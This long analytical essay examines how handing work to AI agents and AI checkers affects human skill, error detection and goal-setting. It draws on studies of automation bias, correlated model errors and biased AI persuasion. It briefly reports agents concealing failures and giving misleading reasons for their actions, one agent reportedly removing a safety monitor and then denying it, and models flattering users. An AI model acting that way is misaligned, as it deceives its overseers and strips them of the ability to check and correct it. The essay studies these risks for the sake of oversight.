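Employers may have trouble seeing the problem for a similar reason. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI adoption mostly show how workers use skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether anyone is forming new ones. Anthropic's finding that people who know a subject direct Claude better, for example, shows that expertise is valuable now, but not that the next group of employees will acquire it. The paper notes that experiments repeatedly find that people perform better with AI but that their ability without it afterward is unchanged or lower, though the result varies a lot with how people and AI interact. It doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

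### Whether people still need these skills

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Several worried about what it calls the "paradox of supervision," in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose by using it. One employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely for the work than about being unable to do it alone.

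Another explained that an engineer who tracks down a difficult fault by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, but learns how the system works along the way. When Claude goes straight to the fault, the engineer saves time but misses the understanding needed to recognize a bad change later. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only an experienced person would have recognized as a problem.

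Some employees occasionally did a task without Claude to stay sharp. Others weren't worried. One agreed that their skills were fading, but no longer needed those skills and thought they could come back if necessary. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third objected to the idea of "getting rusty" because it implies that programming will one day return to the way it was.

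Programmers have given up skills before. Early programmers managed the computer's memory by hand. When programming languages began to handle it, most programmers lost a deep understanding of how memory works, and few people would want to go back. If agents continue this trend, Ana's knowledge of payment code may be as dispensable as knowledge of memory is to most programmers today.

I think this is right about some skills, such as remembering the exact spelling of commands. But programmers could stop thinking about memory because the language handles it by fixed rules, and they seldom have to judge the result. An agent that shortens a booking form decides what to leave out, and somebody has to judge that decision. The hope that skills will come back is also more reasonable for Ana than for Ben, who has none to recover.

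The interviews recorded what people noticed and feared but didn't measure how much skill they lost. The company interviewed the first 53 employees who responded. They weren't anonymous, and they were using models from mid-2025. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, but that answer is probably out of date by now.

AI can also teach. Some of the interviewed employees said they learned faster with it, and the people who questioned the assistant about Trio seem to have learned well. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors, some trained with AI and some without. Those who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. The sample was very small, and the inexperienced Norwegians showed no lasting gain, but neither result suggests that AI harms beginners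 who still do the examination themselves.

### Which skills checking and goal-setting need

Shen and Tamkin consider three skills especially important for checking code: finding errors, reading code, and understanding the ideas behind the tools. They expect low-level code writing to matter less as AI improves. Ana could therefore forget much of how to write payment code and still review it well, provided she still understands how payments fail. But people have usually learned how code fails by writing and repairing it, as the participants without AI did.

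A reviewer also needs to know what the work is for, as the example of the shortened form showed. Setting goals depends even more on knowing customers and restaurants, and also requires some idea of what is technically possible. Much of this knowledge goes out of date. Someone who understood customers perfectly in 2025 may be wrong about them in 2026 without having forgotten anything, and so is more like Chloe than Ana.

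None of the studies above measured whether people get worse at choosing goals after they start directing agents. The evidence on checking is only slightly better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. Gan and Gan conclude that neither the medical nor the aviation evidence isolates the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to detect errors on their own. The colonoscopy studies come closest, but they tested whether doctors could find growths in a patient, not mistakes in an AI's work.

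Gan and Gan propose a study that would link records of people's work to repeated tests of what they can detect. For software, researchers could have reviewers look for planted faults in code without AI, then repeat the test with new faults every few months. Randomly chosen reviewers would keep diagnosing faults by hand while the others left it to agents. Everyone would get a briefing on the current system before each test, so that people in Chloe's position wouldn't seem to have lost their skill. Researchers would also record how long each person spent looking, to help separate lost skill from lower effort, which wasn't possible in the Polish study.

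A similar test of goal-setting would be harder to build, because there is no agreed list of the goals a team should have chosen. Researchers could use old cases in which the right decision later became clear. For example, they might give people a month of unsorted customer messages from before a company discovered a serious problem, and see who notices the problem.

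## What happens when AI also checks the work

When human reviewers tire, skim or lose their skills, a company can hand their work to an AI checker, an AI system that verifies the actions or output of another AI system. An AI checker reads the last change of the day as carefully as the first, and it can keep up with however many changes the agents produce. On some tasks it also catches far more problems than people do, as it did with the dangerous commands that most of Anthropic's testers approved, so relying only on people to approve such commands would be a weaker check.

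### The work that remains for people

Suppose the booking team adds an AI checker that examines every change before release. Of 1,000 changes, it clears 980 and passes the other 20 to the team because it can't decide. The team decides on those 20, checks some of the 980 to see whether they should have been cleared, and reviews every change itself if the checker stops working.

The checker flags the 20 doubtful changes for the team, but if it confidently clears a faulty change, the team never sees that change. The doubtful changes are also hard, and a newcomer like Ben no longer sees the easy ones he might have learned from.

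Reviewing changes the checker has cleared is another search for rare problems. If one in 1,000 is faulty and someone reads 50 a week, they will encounter a fault about once every 20 weeks, and they still have to recognize it. Reading the checker's account of its own reasoning would be quicker, but the UK AI Security Institute finds that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

The team also gets little practice at taking over completely, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described in automated plants.

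### Automation bias

People who work with an automated aid can make two kinds of error, and psychologists call the tendency to make them automation bias. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Ana makes one if the AI checker clears a change that charges customers twice and she approves it without looking at the payment code. If the checker reports that a harmless box on the form is a security risk and she removes the box, she makes an error of commission, which is following the aid's advice when it is wrong.

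*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency toward machines that work steadily. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

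Parasuraman and Manzey explain both problems mainly by where people direct their attention, which makes it less surprising that the remedies failed. Telling a reviewer to double-check doesn't give them more time or take away their other tasks. Practice with a good aid may even make things worse, because a reviewer who checks it 50 times and finds it right each time has learned that checking is a waste of effort. Expertise doesn't help either if the expert doesn't look. Ana might still recognize a double charge if she read the code, but a refresher course wouldn't make her read it.

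It often makes sense for Ana to defer to the checker, because if it is right more often than she is, she will do better by following it than by overruling it whenever she feels unsure. But the team added her approval to get a second opinion, and if she always follows the checker, her approval doesn't provide one.

### How a better checker can weaken the fallback

A company can also lose its ability to take over from AI even when no one is careless. Gan and Gan model an organization that has to catch a certain kind of error, with help from an AI checker that is sometimes unavailable.

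Their model uses d′, the measure of how well a reviewer tells faulty work from sound work, and assumes that separate sources of evidence add up:

(d′)² = B + K + G.

B is the evidence available without special training, such as a page that fails to load. K is the reviewers' skill. G is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails.

If B = 0.25, K = 2.46 and G = 6.25, their sum is 8.96, and d′, the square root of that sum, is about 2.99. An organization that accepts objections to 5% of the sound changes then catches 91% of the faulty ones. When the checker fails, G is lost, the sum drops to 2.71 and d′ falls to about 1.65. At the same 5% rate, the organization then catches 50% of the faulty changes.

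The value of extra skill depends on how good the checker is. With the same B and the same 5% limit, raising K from 2 to 3 has these effects:

| Checker's contribution (G) | Faults caught with K = 2 | Faults caught with K = 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 points |
| 2.25 | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| 6.25 | 89.8% | 92.5% | 2.7 points |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

The best checker leaves so few errors that more skill can hardly reduce them. In symbols, let m be the probability of missing an error while the checker works. Gan and Gan's condition is

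∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0.

More skill always lowers m, but under this condition each extra unit lowers it by less as the checker improves.

Maintaining skill costs money because people must train or do some of the work by hand, and both take time that the organization could save by automating. Without either, people lose part of their skill in each period. An organization that weighs the cost of maintaining skill against the harm from missed errors will maintain less of it once it has a better checker. The organization in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm itself, so complacency and indifference to customers don't explain the result.

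Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in their checkers. In each, the checker works for a long time and then fails:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

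These results are simulated, and a period doesn't represent any particular length of time. At the moment of failure, the organization with the strongest checker does little better than people without special training, who would catch about 13%. It starts rebuilding its skill immediately, and after ten periods it is only about 6 points behind the organization with the weakest checker.

The organization with the strongest checker could have kept as much skill as the one with the weakest, but this would have raised the share of errors it caught while the checker worked from 99.3% to only about 99.9%. Even with less skill, it misses fewer errors on average over a long history in which the checker is down a fifth of the time: 8.8%, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker.

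That average holds only if errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. If a large software update disables the checker and introduces faults, many of the errors occur when people are least able to catch them. Organizations may also have weaker incentives than the one in the model. With the middle checker, an organization that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors, rather than 50%, when the checker first fails.

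For the booking team, an outage may not matter much, because the team can stop releasing changes until the checker is back. An unnoticed failure is more dangerous. The software might change so much that the checker no longer recognizes faults in it but keeps approving changes. Gan and Gan's organization knows when its checker has failed and starts retraining it, but the booking team would have no reason to retrain a checker that still seemed to work.

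Better checkers don't always make skill less valuable. Some tools help experts most, such as a detailed record of payments that only someone who knows payments can interpret. In the model, skill and the checker can also reinforce each other if the organization tolerates objections to fewer than about 2.3% of sound changes and catches less than half of the faults. Under such a strict limit, one weak source of evidence seldom justifies an objection, but two together may. For example, with a 1% limit, the first unit of skill adds about 8 points to detection without a checker and about 9 with a weak one (G = 1). But even under a strict limit, improving a checker that can already catch at least half of the faults without specialists doesn't lead the organization to invest more in skill.

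A better checker may leave people with less practice, which may make them worse at detecting problems. Nobody has yet traced this whole sequence in a real organization, though the Polish colonoscopy results fit it. Gan and Gan also say that their formula doesn't apply if checks that look independent share the same errors, because the evidence from those checks can then no longer be added together.

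### Mistakes that checkers share

The booking team could add a second AI checker instead of keeping people in practice. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1% of all faults. But if the second misses 60% of the faults that the first missed, both will miss 6% of all faults.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

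p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example, 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures this overlap most directly. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With an average error rate of 32%, this means a second model was wrong on about 59% of the pairs that the first got wrong, so the 60% in the example is plausible.

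Kohli converted the correlation into a number of independent votes. With n judges and an average correlation r, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is about 2.2 for the nine models. At the same correlation, no panel could exceed 2.6, however many models joined it. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11.

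The right answer in this test was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the pairs. So some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. But Kohli found a similar lack of independence when models had to pick the better of two AI answers, so disputed sentences probably don't fully explain it.

Other studies find shared mistakes in different subjects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of multiple-choice questions, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it gave the less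 accurate ones too much credit, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions some model had the right answer but the vote did not.

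*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This comparison is less convincing because all forecasters miss in the same direction when something surprising happens, which raises the correlation, and because the human figures come from an earlier study.

A company might try to avoid shared mistakes by buying its agents and its checker from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true. They used two methods to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the second method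 it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Replacing one of them with a checker that misses 5% reduces that share to 2.9%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. A company should therefore choose its second checker mainly for accuracy and treat a different developer as a small bonus.

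Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to reveal some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. Suppose two models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they also accept the true one. The contradictions expose those six errors, but the other four look like confident, correct answers. The method therefore works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a company would most like to use.

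These studies mostly tested how models judge a text or answer a question. A checker that runs the booking software and sees a customer charged twice has evidence that doesn't depend on such judgments, so its errors may overlap less with those of the agent that wrote the code. But the checker still has to include a test for double charges, and similar models may leave out the same tests.

People can share an AI checker's errors too, even though they may seem more independent. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI checker missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the checker's. Some commands may have been hard for both to recognize as dangerous. A person and a model can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same incorrect document.

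### Checking against a specification and judging the specification

A specification states what finished work has to do. For the shortened booking form, the specification was a set of tests, and none covered the box for special requests. An AI checker could run all of them in seconds and correctly report that the form passed. Ten checkers from ten developers would have reported the same, because they would all have used the same incomplete tests. Choosing different models would not remove this shared error, since it comes from the specification.

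To catch the problem, someone has to judge whether the specification is right. AI systems do well when people give them a problem and a way to score the answer. For example, the best model in *TasteVal* chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad model behavior that existing tests can measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced this behavior.

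AI agents do less well at deciding what is worth doing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar judgment in AI safety research, where an experiment often can't settle whether a proposal is worth pursuing. An AI model wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments on pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. A model had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

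The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred choice 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored close to chance, including some that lead on general tests of agents.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test gives little evidence about which model is best. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. The models may also have a narrower problem with pairs that answered the same question, where they seemed to focus too much on how well each proposal answered it.

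The human judgments used as the standard are also uncertain. Before their discussions, researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time, and the 77% applies to cases that Baig and colleagues selected for strong opinions. The test measures agreement with experienced people, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Still, the near-chance scores give a team little reason to let these models decide alone which proposals deserve the team's time. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

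An AI checker might already help with specifications by suggesting what a team has overlooked. If someone on the booking team asked who could lose out when the form got shorter, a current model might well mention people who use wheelchairs. The team would still have to find out whether customers had used the box to ask about stairs. If they had, the team could add a test that customers can request a table they can reach without steps, and the AI checker could apply that test to every later change.

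## Whether people can choose good goals from what agents report

The booking team can't decide to help customers who need a table they can reach without steps until someone on the team learns that the shortened form doesn't work for them. People often find out what they want this way, by meeting a situation they didn't anticipate when they set their goal. If goals usually improve this way, setting them depends on observing the results, and a team that leaves all the observing to agents gives up part of its goal-setting, even if it still writes every instruction.

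People need accurate information to choose goals well, and agents might supply more of it than people could gather themselves. But it is disputed whether people form their goals through contact with the situation. If they do, even an accurate summary could leave them with worse goals than direct contact would.

### Knowing the facts and understanding the situation

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, gave the standard account of situation awareness in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She divided it into three levels:

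1. Perception: someone on the booking team reads that a customer arrived at a restaurant and found stairs.
2. Comprehension: the reader connects the stairs with the box that the agent removed from the form.
3. Projection: the reader realizes that more customers will be turned away as more restaurants adopt the new form.

In Endsley's theory, goals and perception influence each other. A pilot who wants to land looks for information relevant to landing, but a warning light can make the pilot drop that goal and deal with a fire. An agent can be very good at finding information relevant to an existing goal. If the team asks why customers abandon bookings, the agent looks for facts about abandoned bookings. That search could miss the message about the stairs, which is relevant to a goal the team doesn't have yet.

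Agents could still prevent many errors. In 1996, Debra Jones and Endsley classified errors of awareness in aviation incident reports and found that about three-quarters were failures of perception. Software doesn't get tired of reading messages, so it should help most with failures of this kind.

Comprehension may be harder to hand over. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The amount of control varied:

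| Condition | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing a recommendation |
| Consent | The system, if the person agreed |
| Veto | The system, unless the person objected |
| Full automation | The system alone |

Then the expert system failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Under full automation, people still perceived the facts about as well as before but understood them less well. Keeping some control reduced this loss of understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working with the information and were only receiving it.

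A person could therefore read an agent's report, remember every fact in it and still not see what the facts imply. This is a warning for the booking team, but the experiment measured how quickly people chose a route to a destination that someone else had set. Nobody had to decide whether the destination was right, so applying the result to goal-setting is an inference.

A later experiment with 30 people had more mixed results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber separated four jobs in a simulated control task: monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Automating the last job helped most while everything worked, but participants recovered less well when the automation failed. They had higher situation awareness and a lower workload when the computer chose among the options. People relieved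 of one decision may use the time to look around, so the effect of delegation on awareness depends on which job they give up and whether they can still see the situation.

### Goals that people discover by acting

In *Democracy and Education* (1916), the philosopher John Dewey wrote that an aim begins as a tentative sketch and that "the act of striving to realize it tests its worth." He thought that aims imposed from outside an activity tend to be rigid because they don't respond to the conditions people meet while carrying it out. When agents do all the work, the team's aims come from outside the activity in this sense.

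Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that planners can't collect all the information first and look for a solution afterward, because the information they need depends on which solution they have in mind. They were writing about "wicked problems" such as poverty, which have no definitive description. A planner who sees poverty as a lack of jobs will study the economy, while one who blames poor education will study schools.

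An agent that gathers information for the booking team has the same difficulty. The team can ask how many customers have trouble with stairs only after someone has thought of access as part of the problem. Until then, the agent could report thousands of facts and has little reason to choose the number of customers who struggle with stairs.

The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Flexecution as a Paradigm for Replanning, Part 1*, applied the idea to projects whose goals are vague or in conflict. "Flexecution", short for flexible execution, means changing the goal because of something people discover while carrying out the plan, whereas ordinary flexibility means changing only the plan. The *Management by Discovery Model* on Klein's website extends this to managers, who often have to start before they know exactly what they want and do better if they can revise their objectives as they go.

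In *Management by discovery*, Klein gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office copier. The average machine was soon making more than 10,000 copies a month. Office workers could hardly have reported a need for that many copies before they had the machine, so even the most diligent survey of their complaints might have missed it. Klein also credits software firms with developing short cycles of review and revision after years of rejected products. He contrasts these with tying payments to the original schedule, which suits orderly tasks but discourages discovery.

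Dewey, Rittel and Webber, and Klein argued from cases and experience and didn't show how often good goals come from direct contact. Their arguments also don't imply that people must do the work by hand. Someone who watches five customers struggle with a form may learn more about what the form should do than the programmer who wrote it.

Agents can speed up this kind of discovery. If an agent can build three versions of a form in an afternoon, the team can try all three with customers and find out what it wants sooner than it could in 2024. The benefit shrinks when other agents run the trials and report which version did best, because they will compare the versions using whatever measure the team already had.

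### A calculation with a drifting goal

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the right goal for the booking team is a single number, the days of work it should spend each month on customers with special requests. This number drifts up or down at random as customers and restaurants change. Its monthly change has a variance (average squared change) of 1, so a typical change is one day.

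Once a month, someone reads the mail and estimates the number from it, also with an error variance of 1. The team then combines this observation with its previous estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Let P be the variance of the team's error after one observation. A month of drift raises it to P + 1, and the next observation lowers it to (P + 1) / (P + 2). The uncertainty settles when these two effects cancel out:

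P = (P + 1) / (P + 2), so P² + P − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is about 0.62. The square root of that is 0.79, so the team is typically wrong by about 0.8 days.

If the team stops observing, drift adds 1 to the variance every month. After a year the variance reaches about 12.6, and the typical error is 3.6 days.

Now suppose an agent takes over the mail. It is as precise as the person was, but because it files messages about stairs under "restaurant problems", every report implies three days too few. The team doesn't know this and goes on combining the reports as before. Its estimate moves toward the biased figure:

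| Months since the change | Mean squared error if the team keeps observing | If observation stops | If biased reports replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 3.62 | 8.64 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 9.62 | 9.62 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 12.62 | 9.62 |

In the last column, the error settles at about 9.6, which is the original 0.62 plus the square of the bias, but the team still believes it is 0.62.

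For the first nine months, the team would be better off with no reports than with biased ones. After that, biased reports are more accurate than none, because they still follow changes in the right number, though they are three days too low. But a team with biased reports thinks it is typically wrong by less than a day, while a team without reports knows that its uncertainty has grown to 12.6 and has a reason to go and look.

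The team soon can't tell from the reports alone that anything is wrong. The first biased report differs from what the team expected by three days on average, or about 1.9 standard deviations. That would be noticeable, but the team could easily mistake it for a change in what customers want. By the third month, the average difference is less than half a day, because the team's expectations have moved toward the agent's biased reports.

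Real goals are rarely a single number. A team that watched its agents closely might also suspect a bias long before it could measure one. The size of the bias is invented too, and all the results depend on it.

### How reports shape goals

An agent's report can influence the team's goal through what it leaves out, which options it offers and how it words them.

A summary of many messages has to leave out most of what they say. If 2,000 messages arrive in a month and six mention stairs, an agent that correctly lists the ten most common topics will leave out the stairs. Customers who learned beforehand that they couldn't ask about access may never have written.

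*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports, or give reasons that don't match what drove their actions. When several agents work together, one may also fail to pass on information that another needs. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A false report like this is more serious than the missing messages about stairs, but someone with the logs can prove it false.

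The choice of options matters even when people can refuse them. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which models votes where an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept it or keep the existing one. Suppose the booking team would ideally spend 10 days a month on special requests and now spends 2. If it dislikes spending too many days as much as too few, it prefers any proposal between 2 and 18 days to the current 2. Being able to refuse protects it only from proposals that are worse than the present arrangement. If it now spent 8 days, it would prefer only proposals between 8 and 12, so the proposer has more freedom when the present situation is worse.

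People who direct agents can do more than Romer and Rosenthal's voters, since they can ask for a different plan or write their own. But they don't always do this well. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. An agent's list of options may hinder a person's own ideas as well as add to them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, so approving the plan can replace looking at the result.

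Wording can change a choice even when the facts and options stay the same. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the descriptions counted the people who would be saved, 72% chose the certain program, compared with 22% when the descriptions counted deaths.

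An agent could tell the booking team that 96% of last month's 2,000 customers booked without needing help, or that 80 customers couldn't book a suitable table. Both could be true, since 80 is 4% of 2,000, but the second is much more likely to make someone ask who those 80 customers are.

### Experiments on AI influence

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested something close to goal-setting. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans played a mayor dividing city funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drew up a budget, discussed it with an AI model, and then made a final one. Some of the models had a hidden liberal or conservative bias. People who used a biased model moved their budgets toward its bias, even when it opposed their own party's view. Knowing more about AI was only weakly related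 to resisting the bias.

This influence can also occur without a conversation. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had 2,582 people write short texts about public questions while an AI model offered to complete their sentences. When its suggestions favored one side, the writers' own opinions shifted toward that side, and most of them didn't notice the bias. Warning them about it beforehand or telling them afterward didn't reduce the effect. These results suggest that knowing agents wrote the summaries would do little to protect the booking team from slanted wording.

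Persuasive reports may also be less accurate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with AI models about political issues. Models persuaded people most when they filled their answers with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. A conscientious manager would ask an agent for a report full of figures, but the reader usually can't tell from the amount of detail whether the report is right.

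In all three studies, researchers told models to push a view or trained them to persuade. The studies show that AI can change people's opinions and priorities, but not that an agent without such instructions or training changes a team's goals by much.

Another problem is that models in ordinary use can flatter users, who may trust them more for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which AI models endorsed users' behavior more often than other people did when judging the same situations. Users preferred and trusted the more flattering models. The paper also cites Sharma and colleagues' study of real conversations with Claude, in which some users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality, and users rated those conversations favorably. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

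A flattering agent would be more likely to tell the booking team that "fewer abandoned bookings" is an excellent goal, and to supply evidence of progress toward it, than to push the team toward an aim of its own. The team would enjoy the flattery more than a deliberate push, but it may do as much harm, because the team needs to find out when its goal is wrong.

### When agents work out the goal themselves

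No instruction covers every case, so agents also have to guess what people would want. OpenAI addressed this in October 2026 when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Instructions are usually the clearest evidence of what people value, but not the only evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes a new section on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend.

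The change is partly one of emphasis. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described models that follow a chain of command and don't pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. The updated Model Spec keeps the chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

An agent that followed the new Spec might have kept the box on the booking form. It could infer from the team's instruction to shorten the form that the team wanted to make booking easier and didn't want to shut anyone out. The Spec also requires agents to get explicit, specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. An agent that recognized the loss of the box as such a harm would have asked first.

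The Spec limits how far this inference should go. The passage Mowshowitz quotes criticizes both purely literal obedience and "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences a person has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes one of the Spec's own examples of how this should work. A user once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering the cake right away would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would take that request too far. GPT should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would rather wait a while before deciding. Models should also keep what users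 said separate from what the models inferred.

Both wishes in this example already exist, and the model only has to combine them. Dewey and Klein were concerned with goals that people don't have yet. If nobody on the booking team has thought about stairs, an agent won't find a view about them in the team's past messages. The agent can still guess from the values most people share, and here it would probably guess well. It has less evidence when the team would have to choose between two things it cares about, such as a faster form for most customers and a more helpful one for a few.

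Inference from context can also become circular. Suppose the agents report for a year that customers want speed, and the team asks for faster forms in response. An agent that studies the team's requests will conclude that the team values speed, and may then write more about speed in its next report. Each step is reasonable, but the team's apparent preference came partly from the agents. Keeping users' statements separate from the model's inferences doesn't prevent this, because the team did ask for faster forms.

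OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, where a team would most need the agent to know to ask.

### Boards, ministers and commanders

People have long set goals for organizations they can't observe directly. A company's directors may meet a few times a year and read papers that its managers wrote. A health minister can't visit every hospital, and a general sees almost none of the fighting. Many large organizations still choose sensible goals, which suggests that people can set goals well without seeing the situation firsthand.

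Distance from the work can even improve a decision. A manager who answers 40 messages a day knows those 40 customers well but may forget the thousands who never write. An agent can read all the messages, count how often each problem occurs and answer follow-up questions in minutes. Human subordinates also often hide bad news to protect their careers, a motive the agent doesn't have.

In the drifting-goal example, suppose the agent's reports are much more precise than a person's reading of the mail, with an error variance of 0.1 instead of 1. Without any bias, the team's uncertainty would settle at about 0.09 instead of 0.62. Even with a bias of up to about 0.7 days, the agent's reports would be more accurate than the team's own observation. People who want to keep reading the mail therefore need some reason to think that the agent's bias is larger than that, or that their own is small.

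People also still appear to exercise judgment when agents give them a choice about direction. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Seeing a concrete plan may help people discover what they want. As Dewey would have expected, someone who couldn't have specified the right plan in advance may know at once that the proposed one is wrong.

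This case shows that people can choose good goals without seeing everything for themselves. But boards, ministers and commanders usually have sources of information besides the people they direct. In the United States, a listed company's outside auditor answers to a committee of directors, and the company's managers aren't allowed to control the auditor's appointment. Boards can also learn from rival firms what customers would prefer. The opposition and the press look for failures that a minister's own ministry would rather not report, and in Britain most ministers also hear complaints directly from their constituents.

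In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld described a similar aid for military commanders, the "directed telescope", which let them look directly at any part of the enemy or their own army. Napoleon, for example, sent trusted officers to see for themselves. Van Creveld thought commanders needed this because regular reports become more standardized and less informative as they pass up through an organization.

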